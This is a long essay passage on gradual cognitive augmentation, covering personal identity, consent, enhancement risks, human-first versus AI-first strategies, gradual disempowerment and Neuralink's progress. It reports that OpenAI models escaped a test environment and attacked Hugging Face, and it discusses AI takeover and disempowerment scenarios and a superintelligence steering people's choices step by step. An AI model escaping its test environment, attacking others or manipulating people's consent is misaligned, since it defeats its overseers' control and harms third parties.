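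Anyone who denies that Dave survives seems to need a month in which he stops existing. Chalmers can then divide that month's work into single-neuron replacements and ask which one killed him. An alternative, close to Parfit's view, is that survival comes in degrees and Dave dies a little at a time. Chalmers finds this hard to believe, partly because the ordinary replacement of matter in people's brains might then be killing everyone. He is confident that gradual uploading is the safest kind of uploading, and reasonably confident that the person survives it.

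But he also notices that the argument for gradual replacement may support sudden replacement too. If Dave survives a replacement that takes 100 months, it is hard to see why he would not survive one that takes hours or seconds, and the limit is replacing the whole brain at once. Someone who rejects that conclusion can say that the partly replaced brains in between preserve Dave's identity, however briefly they exist, as a ship may stay the same ship while its owners replace it plank by plank.

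The American philosopher Susan Schneider tells almost the same story in *Future Minds* (2008) but draws the opposite conclusion. She argues against "patternism", the view that a person is a pattern of information that can move to new material. She attributes this view to Kurzweil and most transhumanists, and Moravec's pattern identity is an earlier version of it. She imagines an astronaut whose brain NASA scans, destroys and rebuilds on a distant planet. If the scan had spared the original brain, the astronaut would still be on Earth and the traveler would be somebody else. Schneider holds that the death of one creature cannot change who another one is, so the traveler is somebody else even though the original brain was destroyed. She then imagines a patient who has 1% of her neurons replaced at each visit to the doctor. By the end, the patient has the old pattern in entirely new material,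 just like the traveler, so she too must be a replica. Yet after one visit she is plainly still herself, and no percentage in between could mark the point at which she stops being herself. Schneider concludes that something is deeply wrong with patternism.

Chalmers reasons forward from the patient who is clearly Dave, while Schneider reasons back from the replica. Both assume that no single step can make the difference, so we can't use that assumption to decide which starting point is right. The assumption is also unreliable, since it would imply that a man who loses one hair at a time never goes bald.

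Schneider's comparison between the patient and the traveler is weaker than it looks, because the two have different histories. Scientists built the traveler from a stored description, while the patient never stopped thinking. Only someone who already believes that history is irrelevant must treat them alike. Whether identity is preserved matters less to Parfit, who held that a person could have what matters in survival without strict identity. If surgeons put each half of a person's brain into a different body, that person could not be identical to both of the resulting people, but would have the relation that matters in survival to each.

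Schneider has a better point about enhancement. In *The Future of the Mind*, she imagines someone adding one chip after another for years, and asks, "At what point will you even be you?" If an enhancement removes something essential to a person, she no longer exists to benefit from it, even if the change was gradual. Dave is an easy case because his circuits copy his neurons exactly and his mind stays as it was. Adding a new sense or a much larger memory changes the pattern of the mind, and patternists think a person's survival depends on that pattern.

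Chalmers thinks it reasonable to say that someone survives if she overhauls her mind one component at a time and each stage has reasonable psychological continuity with the last. He and Schneider could both be right, because his claim is about continuity between stages, while she is asking what is left of the person at the end.

Schneider raises a separate worry about the material in Scientific American's *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?* If chips cannot support consciousness, she warns, replacing parts of the brain with them would diminish or end the conscious person. Chalmers thinks this unlikely. If a person's experience faded while the circuits kept his behavior the same, he would at some stage see in black and white but still believe that he saw in color. Chalmers finds it hard to take seriously a mind so badly mistaken about itself, though he admits that the possibility remains. He also predicts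 that people will stop worrying once their friends have had partial replacements and behave normally, which may well happen, although friends who had lost all experience would behave normally too.

Philosophers have not settled any of this. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 of them, which asked about a machine that rebuilds a traveler out of new matter. Of those who answered, 38% leaned toward calling it survival and 31% toward calling it death. Someone facing a real choice might therefore prefer whichever method the most theories approve of. If psychological continuity is enough, a sudden upload probably preserves her as well as a slow one does. If survival requires a living human brain, neither preserves her. Slow replacement gains her something mainly on views in between, such as the view that a person lasts as long as one unbroken stream of consciousness. (Someone who enlarges her mind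 without leaving her living brain has less to fear from a biological theory and more from a psychological one.)

### What there is to gain and to lose

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argues that some posthuman lives would be very good and that becoming posthuman could be good for most people now alive. He sets aside whether the change is feasible, safe or fair. He counts anyone as posthuman who has at least one general capacity (for health, thought or feeling) far beyond what any present human can reach without new technology. By that standard, a person with an ordinary mind who stayed vigorous for three hundred years would qualify.

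Bostrom argues from what people already want. They spend heavily on medicine and education, and those who have the most of an ability seem at least as keen as others to have more of it. A gifted musician works harder at music than someone with no ear for it. If gains in ability are still rewarding at the top of the human range, it would be odd for them to stop being rewarding just above it. Bostrom admits that his evidence about gifted people is anecdotal, and that people may become gifted partly because they wanted the ability so much in the first place. Even so, he places some burden of proof on anyone who thinks the best possible amount of intelligence happens to be about what humans have.

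To show that the person could survive to enjoy all this, he lists conditions under which the case for preserved identity is strongest:

- The change adds or strengthens capacities without sacrificing old ones.
- It happens gradually, over a long period.
- The person chooses each step freely and competently.
- She can still use her old capacities from time to time.
- She keeps her memories and many of her basic desires.
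- She keeps many of her relationships.
- The change fits the story she tells about her life.

Only one of Bostrom's seven conditions concerns speed, and he does not insist on all of them. He thinks someone could remain the same person through a radical change that failed to meet a few, because people do not hold migration or religious conversion to so strict a standard. His main comparison is with growing up. An adult differs from the infant she once was in nearly every mental capacity, yet people would think it a misfortune if she had stayed an infant.

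The comparison with childhood shows that enormous change can be good for the one who changes. It is less helpful for judging what adults might lose, since an infant has no marriage, vocation or settled convictions to outgrow. In Bostrom's description of the early steps, his subject feels healthier, thinks more clearly, takes up the saxophone and starts a novel. He also gives up weekends in the pub with his old friends, who talk about football, and finds new friends who discuss things that now seem more important. Bostrom writes that his life improves "by any reasonable criteria", but his old friends might judge it differently. These changes are still mild compared with those he has undergone by his 170th birthday, when he speaks a language that unaltered humans could not follow.

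Nicholas Agar, a philosopher in New Zealand, worries about losses of this sort. Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, recalls that Agar had earlier defended letting parents enhance their future children, provided this enriched the children's life plans. Agar accepts improvements to levels within or near what humans can now achieve, but rejects those that go far beyond. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he warns that the most dramatic ways of enhancing the mind could kill the person who tries them, that people who live very long lives could lose experiences of great value, and that posthumans could tyrannize everyone else.

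Agar bases these warnings on what he calls species relativism, the view that members of one species may properly value experiences that would be worth nothing to members of another. He grants that people want longer lives and better minds. But a change that serves those wishes could damage other things humans care about, and the resulting posthuman might be unable to recognize it as damage.

The Australian philosopher Russell Blackford accepts part of this in *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford, 2021). Agar thinks posthumans would probably belong to a different species, because they might no longer have children with ordinary humans, but Blackford doubts that much depends on this. He is also unmoved by Agar's prediction that people who never aged would become terrified of accidents. He suggests that human values may include impatience with human limits and need not include a wish to stay human.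 But he assumes that everyone wants to keep the bonds and fellow-feeling that hold people together, and he thinks enhancement should leave those alone.

Bostrom and Agar can agree that an enhanced life would satisfy the enhanced person and still disagree about whether to begin it. Agar asks whether the human who is choosing has reason to want that life. Bostrom thinks that most humans do, because it would give them more of what they already pursue. The answer for any one person would depend on what she loves most. Agar's objection applies much less to a mathematician who mainly wants to understand more than to a woman whose happiness depends on a village where everyone is her equal. If the woman took small steps, she could stop when her neighbors began to bore her, provided that the earlier steps hadn't changed her so much that she no longer minded.

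### Agreeing to what nobody can yet understand

That proviso is half of a problem that the American philosopher L. A. Paul described in *Transformative Experience* (2014). As Blackford explains, Paul is concerned with experiences that teach people something they could not learn in any other way and also change the standards by which they judge the experience. For example, a couple cannot fully know beforehand what having a first child will be like for them, and afterwards they judge it as parents. Paul asks whether the preferences people had before the experience or those they have after it should count.

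The woman who wanted ten times her intelligence by tomorrow faces both difficulties in an extreme form. She cannot know from experience what such a mind is like, and if she approves of the change tomorrow, she will be judging it by standards the change gave her. Lyreskog and McKeown argue that people may be able to know so little about some enhancements beforehand that a rational and informed choice is impossible.

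But people often make transformative choices. They join the army or train as doctors, knowing that they will come out with different values. Blackford thinks they can do this because their present values include some openness to change, and because they have seen other soldiers and doctors. He borrows the philosopher Agnes Callard's distinction between aspiring to a definite role and setting out on an adventure to "find oneself". The first person to become posthuman cannot aspire in this sense, because there are no earlier posthumans to observe or ask, so she can only set out on a risky adventure.

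People enhanced later would have the testimony of those enhanced first. *Cognitive Enhancement as Transformative Experience*, a paper on electrical stimulation of the brain, argues that even when an enhancement is transformative, it may be worth listening to people with close experience of dementia. They have seen how a change in someone's ability to think affects their life, though the change is usually a decline. Such testimony is most useful for modest enhancements. A posthuman describing her life to a human might be like an adult explaining romantic love to a small child, a comparison Bostrom uses for emotions that humans cannot yet feel.

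Paul herself suggests that someone can choose a transformative experience to discover who she will become. That makes the choice reasonable for curious people, but they are agreeing to a gamble. If people can consent to a gamble, they can consent to one that changes them suddenly, so small steps would not be needed to make their consent valid.

Small steps do change what she knows at the time of choosing, and also who does the choosing:

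| | One leap | A hundred small steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Who agrees** | The original person, once | A slightly different person each time |
| **What she knows** | Almost nothing about the far side | What the last step was like, and perhaps the next |
| **Whose values decide** | Those she has always had | Those the earlier steps have left her with |
| **What nobody agrees to** | The details of the result | The whole distance |

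Gradual change therefore does well on Paul's problem about knowledge, because each consent is better informed than consent to a single large change could be. It does badly on her problem about standards, because the process has already altered the person giving each consent.

Whether consenting to each of the hundred steps amounts to consenting to the whole change depends on whether the woman remains the same person. A man who takes out a hundred small loans owes the total, even if he never thought about it, because he signed for each one. Similarly, if the same woman takes all hundred steps, she can't complain that somebody else led her to the end, though she might wish she had considered the total change beforehand. But if she survives only to a degree, the person who consents to the last step is only faintly connected to the woman who took the first, and that person's consent is a poor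 guide to what the original woman would have accepted.

She could deal with this by considering the whole route at the start and agreeing to continue for as long as her later selves, properly informed, wanted to. People do much the same when they leave decisions about old age until they are old. This is real consent to an open-ended process, unlike never having thought about the end at all. Stiegler's heroine, who had turned immortality down, gave no such consent.

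A hundred decisions also give a persuasive helper a hundred chances to influence the person making them. Bostrom cites a survey in which 27% of people said they would like to live to 100 or beyond. Later in the same survey, 64% said living to 100 or more would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise, no smoking, and avoiding alcohol and stress, even though these conditions made the offer less attractive. Bostrom suspects the later question sounded more like a practical choice. If a pollster can shift answers that far by accident, a superintelligence could shift them much further on purpose. It could present each step as a small practical matter and never raise the larger question, to which people tend to say no.

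### A hundred small losses

Small losses can compound over many steps. Suppose that at each step a person keeps a fraction *r* of what she values and permanently loses the rest. After *n* steps, she has *r*ⁿ of it left. Any figures for *r* are illustrative, because nobody has measured anything like it.

| Kept at each step | Number of steps | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 100 | 90% |
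| 99.9% | 1,000 | 37% |

A loss of 1% is easy to miss, but a hundred such losses remove almost two-thirds of what she cared about. The last row covers the same total change as the top row in steps a tenth of the size, and she loses about as much. Smaller steps don't help her if the loss per step shrinks only in proportion, because she has to take more of them.

Gradual change helps because it gives her time to repair losses. Suppose she loses 1% at each step but notices and reverses nine-tenths of that loss before the next. She then loses only 0.1% per step and finishes with 90% instead of 37%. In a sudden transformation, she would lose the whole 63% at once. An observer could see such a large loss more easily, but she would have had no chance to stop it partway.

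A person who is augmented gradually can repair a loss of her values only if she notices it. If each step preserves 99% of her values, she has about 60% of the original ones after 50 steps. She will find almost no change if she compares herself with who she was one step earlier, so to notice the loss she has to compare herself with who she was before the first step.

Even then she may not want the lost things back. Someone who has stopped caring about music does not usually miss it, and she can read in her diary that she once loved it without coming to love it again. Bostrom mentions that many able-bodied people think life would not be worth living if they became paraplegic, while most people who have become paraplegic find life worth living. He takes this as evidence that those who live a life are the best judges of it. But a person can adapt to using a wheelchair, find her life well worth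 living, and still wish she could walk. She still values what she lost, whereas a change to the mind could also make her stop valuing it.

The illustration is too gloomy in some ways. It counts losses but not gains, and most adults have dropped many childhood values without being worse off. It also treats every value as equally likely to be lost. If she protected half of her values from any change, she would keep that half and 37% of the rest, or about 68% in total. Choosing what to protect could matter more than choosing how fast to change, and she is best placed to choose at the beginning, while she still has every value she might want to keep.

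### How fast to grow

If changing means losing this much, she might do better to stop early and stay as she is. But she then faces Vinge's dilemma: a mind that never grows may end up repeating itself, while one that keeps growing may lose touch with the person it was. Bostrom agrees about the risk of repetition. So she may need to grow fast enough to avoid boredom but slowly enough to remain the same person.

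Philosophers disagree about how soon boredom would set in. Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that an immortal life would eventually become unbearably dull. Among the replies Blackford collects, Martha Nussbaum suspected that Williams's fear reflected his own temperament, and Richard Momeyer argued that the world is too varied to exhaust, that repetition need not be boring, and that appetites such as hunger and sexual desire keep returning. If Momeyer is right, a mind of human size could stay content for a very long time, and the slowest safe rate of growth might be close to zero.

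In the winter of 2008–2009, Yudkowsky wrote a series of essays on what he called fun theory. One discusses a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, an uploaded man who has adjusted his mind to enjoy carving table legs and has made more than 160,000 of them. The man is not bored, but Yudkowsky did not want such a future. He thought a good life needs challenges that keep teaching something new. A more intelligent mind uses these up sooner, because it learns the general lesson from fewer examples, but it can also take on problems it could not have understood before. His rule was that people should get smarter fast enough to integrate their old experiences, but not so fast that they cannot integrate their new intelligence.

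The rule includes both limits but gives no number for either. It also bases the upper limit on whether a person can absorb her new abilities, which is somewhat different from whether she stays the same person. She could absorb each increase and still gradually become someone her original self would not recognize.

Bostrom returned to the subject in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about how people might live once technology has solved their practical problems. He distinguishes feeling bored from having a boring life. A sufficiently advanced technology could switch the feeling off, as Moravec's patient partly did. If only the feeling matters, nobody has to grow to escape it. But switching it off is itself a change to what a person cares about, and perhaps a larger one than learning some new mathematics. It also removes the warning that the person's life has begun to repeat.

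If growing makes her lose part of herself, growing slowly may only postpone the loss. Suppose, again as an illustration, that each doubling of her mind keeps 95% of what she values. After 14 doublings, her mind is some 16,000 times its original size and she has about half of what she valued left. That takes 1,400 years if she doubles every century and 14,000 if she doubles every millennium, but the loss is the same. To keep more, she would have to lose less with each doubling, for instance by adding new abilities while keeping the old ones in use, as Bostrom's conditions recommend.

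Some philosophers doubt that anyone could remain the same person for so long, however slow the change. Walter Glannon argued that memories and plans could not preserve a person's identity for even 200 years. Bostrom replies that he can easily imagine projects that would take him several centuries, that old people often remember their youth well, and that better memory would remove much of the problem. He adds that it could be good to go on developing even if he did not remain the same person over several centuries. This concedes a lot, since he is defending the claim that becoming posthuman could be good for *us*, but it fits Parfit's idea that what matters in survival can come in degrees.

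People also don't choose their speed entirely alone. Bostrom describes a Mr. Bloggs, who is devoted to his wife and would never go against her deepest wishes. One of those wishes is that he not become posthuman, so Bostrom treats him as a special case, for whom the change might be bad all things considered. But suppose Mrs. Bloggs relents and decides to grow too, at half her husband's pace. If he doubles every century and she doubles every two, then after a thousand years he has doubled ten times and she five, and his mind has outgrown hers by a factor of 32. To stay equals, they would have to agree on a rate, and he would have to slow down unless she could bear to speed up.

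## What makes a gradual path workable, and whether it comes before or after superintelligence

The Bloggses can settle on a shared rate of growth only if somebody knows how to enlarge a mind by a chosen amount without damaging it. They also need neighbors whose pace doesn't force them to hurry. Neither condition is easy to meet, and the second raises the question of whether people should augment themselves before anyone builds a superintelligence or wait until one can help.

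### Why a brain is hard to improve

Yudkowsky (1996), in *Algernon's Law*, gave the engineering problem a name. The law states that "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage". Algernon is a mouse in Daniel Keyes's story "Flowers for Algernon", in which an operation makes first the mouse and then a man brilliant, and the gains don't last. Yudkowsky's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

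1. The human brain expanded enormously in recent evolution, so mutations that change it can't be very rare.
2. A simple mutation that made people far more intelligent would probably have turned up by now.
3. If it had helped its carriers leave descendants, it would have spread.
4. It has not spread, so any simple change with that effect must have a cost that outweighs the benefit, at least in the conditions in which humans evolved.

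The main drawback he had in mind was a loss of other abilities. He thought constant stimulation of one part of a child's brain would draw in neurons that would otherwise have served another part. He wanted to do this deliberately, to produce specialists with abilities nobody had had before. His procedure was to find the right emotional center, wire up chimpanzees for a year, and then wire up children. He admitted there was basically no way to predict the side effects. He also insisted on informed consent, "and not from their parents", so a child would have to agree to a change that even the surgeon could not describe. He thought the losses, which the child would have to live with, were acceptable if the specialist was happy and humanity as a whole could then solve more problems.

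Yudkowsky never meant the law to be absolute, and he weakened it over time. When he announced it to the Extropians, it covered any simple enhancement of the mind, but the revised page covers only major ones. By 2002, he said only that such an enhancement was "probably" a disadvantage. That year the Australian writer Damien Broderick asked what had become of the law, because Yudkowsky had just argued that complex organisms offer evolution more and more ways to improve them. Both claims can be true if evolution has already made the easy improvements.

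In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turned the same idea into a test that some enhancements can pass, which they call the "evolutionary optimality challenge." They ask anyone who proposes an enhancement to explain why humans have not already evolved it, and they accept three kinds of answer.

One answer is that conditions have changed. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its energy (60% in newborns). A brain that used more energy was dangerous when food was scarce, but many people today would be glad to burn more calories. The birth canal also limited the size of a baby's head, and babies can now be delivered by caesarean section. Another answer is that evolution favored whatever left more descendants, while people care about many other things, so a change can be worth having even if it would once have meant fewer children. The last answer is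 that engineers have tools and materials that were never available in natural selection.

Some popular enhancements do not clearly pass. Caffeine and modafinil keep people awake, but sleep does more than save energy, and nobody fully understands what else it does.

These answers support small improvements much better than large ones. Brain size correlates with cognitive ability at about 0.33, so it accounts for only about 11% of the variation in ability (0.33² ≈ 0.11), and a slightly bigger brain would probably bring only a modest gain. Cheap food and safe surgery don't explain how anyone could make a mind a thousand times more capable. A proposal like that has to rely on new tools, and Bostrom and Sandberg recommend caution with that answer, because evolution has often done with primitive means what engineers still cannot do.

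In his January 2009 essay "Growing Up Is Hard", Yudkowsky argued that each part of the brain evolved alongside the others and works properly only while they stay roughly as they are. His example was Williams syndrome, a genetic condition in which the back of the cortex is unusually small but the frontal lobes are of ordinary size. People with the syndrome are extremely sociable and often talk fluently, but as children they lack the normal fear of strangers, and some never learn basic arithmetic. Following the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, Yudkowsky thought that signals from the frontal lobes dominate because they meet less competition. If so, enlarging a healthy person's frontal lobes might upset the balance in a similar way.

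Some of Yudkowsky's readers thought he made the brain sound too fragile. One suggested that people with Williams syndrome talk well because talking is what they can practice. Another pointed to patients who recover from terrible injuries, and proposed enlarging the frontal cortex a little, waiting a few years for the brain to adjust, and then enlarging it again. Yudkowsky's essay already contained a reply to this plan. The first few changes might succeed by using up whatever slack the brain has, leaving none for the sixth. In that case, a run of successes would be poor evidence that the next step was safe.

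### What small steps allow, and what they cost

Even so, small steps make mistakes much easier to trace. Suppose surgeons want to make 20 changes to a woman's brain. If they make them all at once and she becomes paranoid, the cause could be any of the 20 changes or any of the 190 pairs. If they make one change at a time and she becomes paranoid after the eighth, they can try undoing the eighth. Even if the cause is the eighth and the third together, undoing the eighth should return her brain to a state that worked, provided the rest of it has not already rewired itself.

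When a change can't be undone, another change may be needed to correct its faults. Pearce (2012) gives an example from genetics in *The Biointelligence Explosion*. In 1999 Joe Tsien's team gave mice extra copies of a gene involved in learning, and the mice learned faster. Researchers later found that these "Doogie mice" were also more sensitive to pain. A person who wanted the same improvement might add a variant of a second gene to dull the pain, but some mutations of that gene remove the ability to feel pain, which is dangerous. Each correction needs testing, alone and in combination with the others.

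The steps also have to be slow enough for hidden faults to appear. Yudkowsky warned that some forms of madness might take a long time to show. If every step needs two years of observation, 100 steps take 200 years. Pearce expects proper trials of genetic enhancement in humans to take decades, and doubts that they would be conclusive, because nearly everyone's genes are unique. He expects impatient people to experiment on themselves instead, helped by software, and grants that accidents and personal tragedies are likely.

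Delay could also lead to many deaths, since about 60 million people die each year and putting off a cure for aging and disease by ten years could mean up to 600 million deaths. But a cure for aging can come before greater intelligence. Doctors could offer the cure at once and increase intelligence slowly, as in the thousand-year holiday of Yudkowsky's Pause. The deaths are a strong argument against gradual augmentation only if people must become much more intelligent before they can find the cures.

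Those who wait for evidence also fall behind those who supply it. Suppose that each step makes a person 10% more capable and takes two years, and that a cautious group starts ten years after the pioneers. The pioneers are then always five steps ahead, and

1.1⁵ ≈ 1.6,

so they stay about 60% more capable for as long as both groups keep to that pace. The followers could catch up by taking the proven steps faster, but only if the pioneers share what they have learned and do not use their lead to stop them. The pioneers, for their part, run risks that the followers avoid.

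A very capable helper would remove much of the need for trial and error. In the 2009 essay, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that could alter one part of a brain while adjusting the five things that depend on it and the twenty that depend on those. Such an AI might be able to make even a sudden change without driving anyone mad. Yudkowsky still wanted it to find a gradual path, because he thought that making someone a hundred times smarter at once would amount to replacing them. As the helper becomes more capable, the case for small steps depends less on engineering and more on identity and consent.

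### Rivals who do not wait

A group that grows carefully may share the world with one that does not. In an illustration with invented rates, both groups start with an ability of 1, but the careful group doubles its ability every ten years while its rival doubles every year.

| Years passed | Careful group | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 32 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 4 | 1,048,576 |

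A head start doesn't help much. Even if the careful group started out a thousand times as capable, its rival would catch up in about eleven years. No one can measure ability on such a scale. The rival may also hit a limit or go mad before then, or have no wish to harm anyone. But the careful group would be relying on luck or the rival's goodwill, and if its members were afraid, they would probably speed up.

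People can therefore safely go slowly only if everyone does, or if something powerful enough protects those who do. The first option, general restraint, would have to cover AIs as well as people. One successful cheater could defeat it, which is the weakness Yudkowsky saw in Synchronization. Pearce calls it an open question how far governments could control people who edit their own genes. AI projects that need enormous data centers are easier to find than a person with a gene-editing kit, so restraint might work for AI, the faster and more dangerous technology, but fail for gene editing.

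The other option is a guardian like the Sysop, which is already a superintelligence. People would have to build it before they had grown enough to understand it well.

### Humans first, AI first, or both together

Ray Kurzweil hopes to avoid the choice. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* forecast that AI would reach human-level intelligence around 2029 and that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045 (summarized in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). He kept both dates in a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), where he expects microscopic robots to link the outer layer of the brain to computers outside the body in the 2030s. On this view, people will be adding the machines to themselves, so they won't be in a race against them.

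His own dates leave a gap of sixteen years. If AI merely doubled its ability each year after 2029, it would be

2¹⁶ = 65,536

times as capable by 2045. A person who joined such a system would contribute very little of the thinking. Kurzweil accepts that the nonbiological part will come to dominate, and regards it as part of the person all the same. That may be right for someone who grew into it in stages and can still direct it. It is harder to believe of someone who connects late to a system that others own and that works just as well without her. The merger also has to keep attracting people (and investors) when a machine with no human attached is faster and needs no surgery.

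Pearce defends a biological version of the same idea. He expects people to use "narrow" AI, which handles particular tasks but lacks general intelligence, to design improvements to their own genes, and then to use their better minds to design better tools. This would work well as long as the AI stayed narrow. He says genetic change is slow and AI progress is fast, and he expects improvements passed down through generations to take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. Editing the genes of living adults would be quicker, but it would still have to keep up with software that developers can copy and test overnight.

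Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued for augmenting humans before building superintelligence in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They hold that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, so governments should agree to stop anyone from building one. A halt would leave the safety problem unsolved, and they see augmenting human intelligence as one of the more promising ways out. Much smarter researchers might be able to tell which plans for a safe superintelligence would work, and to admit it when none would.

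The new plan is consistent with Yudkowsky's 1999 claim that a human could not become a Power without a Power's help, because it doesn't require anyone to become a Power. It needs people who are perhaps somewhat more intelligent than the cleverest humans so far, and changes of that size have the best chance of passing Bostrom and Sandberg's test. His estimate of the AI route has changed more. In 1999 he gave AI a fair chance of being benevolent by default, but by 2025 he thought nobody knew how to make it benevolent. His continuing doubts about augmentation fit the plan as long as there is a halt, since without one the researchers would be altering their brains in a hurry.

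One objection is that the halt would have to last a very long time, because children whose parents chose their genes would need twenty years or more to become researchers, and nobody has a proven way to make adults more intelligent. Every government with the means to build a superintelligence would have to hold back throughout. Another objection is that smarter people could build a dangerous AI sooner, either secretly or in the sincere belief that they had solved the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal requires augmentation to improve judgment at least as much as technical skill, but a gene or an implant might improve only technical skill.

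Vinge had worried that amplified humans would form a sinister elite and keep their inherited aggression. Anissimov and Mijic partly answer this in *Is superhuman intelligence feasible, or even desirable?* by suggesting that the most compassionate and selfless people could go first. Careful selection would surely be better than starting with the richest or most ambitious volunteers. But the selectors would need a test that an ambitious person couldn't fake. They would also have to assume that a kind person stays kind as her brain changes, and Williams syndrome shows how much altered brain wiring can affect someone's attitude to other people.

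Supporters of the opposite order want a benevolent superintelligence first and augmentation afterwards. This appeals to them because one success would deal with nearly all the practical problems at once. The superintelligence could understand brains well enough to avoid most errors, protect slow growers from fast ones, and keep people alive while they took their time. This is the plan behind the transition guide, but it leaves the least room for mistakes. Yudkowsky wrote in 2009 that trial and error gives human enhancement some chance of success, while building a safe AI takes extremely precise knowledge. He thought failed AIs would mostly kill everyone, but failed human enhancement might put mad gods in charge of people forever.

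A good superintelligence might not settle everything either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which the philosopher William MacAskill co-wrote, argues that people can make some arrangements, including agreements to share power, only before superintelligence exists. Until then, no party can be sure of winning, so each has a reason to accept a fair division. That reason disappears once one party controls a superintelligence. The same applies to the terms of augmentation, so people who want a guaranteed right to augment themselves, or to be left alone, would do well to secure it while they still have bargaining power.

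Whether to enhance humans or build superintelligence first depends on estimates of how hard it is to make an AI benevolent, how hard it is to improve a brain, and how long a halt to AI development could last. If a halt would collapse within ten years, enhancing humans first would gain little. If nobody can make a superintelligence safe, building it first would be a disaster.

### Slow takeoffs and lost influence

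All this might seem less urgent in a soft takeoff, when people have decades to adapt. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even then, without any AI plotting against it. Their argument begins with the reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do:

1. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy.
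2. They also influence them without trying, because the systems need human work. Wages make up about 60% of the United States economy's output, and consumer spending is about 70% of it.
3. As AI does more of the work, employers and governments depend less on people, and people have less money and less leverage.
4. Firms and countries that keep humans in charge fall behind those that do not, so those that resist gradually lose their place.
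5. Losses in one area spread to others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising.

Moravec proposed taxing his robot companies to give everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies for the same purpose would move the problem to the state. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and cooperative, but it loses that reason if it no longer needs them and instead supports them with money from machines. Moravec relied on voters to control the companies, but he did not explain why a state that didn't need its voters would go on obeying them.

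Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, but AIs make nearly all the decisions and use nearly all the resources. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot afford land, energy or food because AIs can use these resources more profitably. Relative disempowerment is close to the pet human scenario, except that people live on whatever the system still happens to provide and may have no keeper who is fond of them.

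This matters for gradual augmentation because every step needs money, laboratories and permission. Someone who plans to spend fifty years growing could lose all three after twenty. Growing may not free her from competition either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Robin Hanson's picture of a future economy of uploaded humans, in which competition leaves mostly short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people. Hanson's uploads all began as humans, but which of them exist still depends on how useful they are.

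*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes measuring how much influence people still have, limiting what AIs may own or decide, and giving people AI delegates to represent them. The paper expects the limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the more tempting it is to evade, and it says that nobody yet has a convincing plan. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A serious accident or a political backlash could interrupt that progress and give people time to recover some influence. But they would have to act while they still had the means to, and a comfortable decline would give them little warning that they were losing those means.

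Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is much more optimistic about slow change. In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that the takeoff had already started and would feel "impressive but manageable". He argued that new wonders quickly become routine and that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. He expected the singularity to happen "bit by bit" and humans and machines to merge slowly.

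Altman's title sounds like Stiegler's, but Altman uses "gentle" to describe the pace at which society changes, not the gradual augmentation of individuals. He writes very little about how any one person would change. He says that many people will choose to live much as before and that some will probably decide to "plug in". Even decades into a gentle singularity, a person could plug in and be transformed in a single afternoon. Altman also doesn't say whether that person could unplug.

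He also supports his view by comparing progress to an exponential curve, which looks steep ahead and flat behind. The curve looks that way from every point, so people can't judge whether the next changes will be manageable from how manageable recent ones felt. His essay suggests that researchers might one day do a decade's work in a month. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explains why even a tenfold speedup would be hard to live through. If technology sped up that much and people did not, they would have to make decisions as if they were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

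In July 2026, just after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Altman said in an interview, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Brian Jackson, an analyst who spoke to Quiroz-Gutierrez, disagreed because the models were still pursuing a task set by people and OpenAI could still shut them down. Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that anyone who expects the singularity to arrive while life seems normal can count each new capability as a sign of it. Altman is hardly using the word in Vinge's sense, since he expects the future to remain familiar, with families, lakes and new kinds of jobs.

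### What augmentation had achieved by late 2026

Both Kurzweil's merger and Altman's plugging in require a fast connection between brain and computer. The best-known attempt to build one is by Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded in 2016. In *The Merge*, a profile of the company's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, Vance reports that Musk thinks humans and machines may become one. The implant lets Arbaugh, who is paralyzed, move a cursor by thought.

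Neuralink had implanted its device in 21 people by January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, which draws on the company's own announcements. By November the number was above 30, and AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026) reported that the United States Food and Drug Administration had allowed a larger trial to begin. Its subjects are people severely paralyzed by ALS, a disease of the nerves that control movement, and doctors will follow them for up to 24 months. The decision does not allow Neuralink to sell the implant for general use.

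The results are impressive as medicine. An able-bodied person using a mouse conveys about 8 to 10 bits of information per second, and several participants have reached that range. Some have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. In October 2026 Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits per second and claimed this beat most able-bodied people. ETV Bharat's *Elon Musk's Company Sets World Record* (2026) notes that nobody had independently checked the comparison. In a separate trial, a man who had lost the ability to speak called his wife using a generated voice, and Tesla Mag reports that he could also start an AI agent by thinking a phrase.

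The implant has done much less than the scenarios describe. In 1993 Vinge thought a link of 100 bits per second might be feasible, about nine times the new record. Even a faster link would not make the user more intelligent, because the device only reads signals from the part of the brain that controls movement and turns them into commands. It restores abilities lost to illness or injury, but the thinking still happens in the brain or in an ordinary computer outside it.

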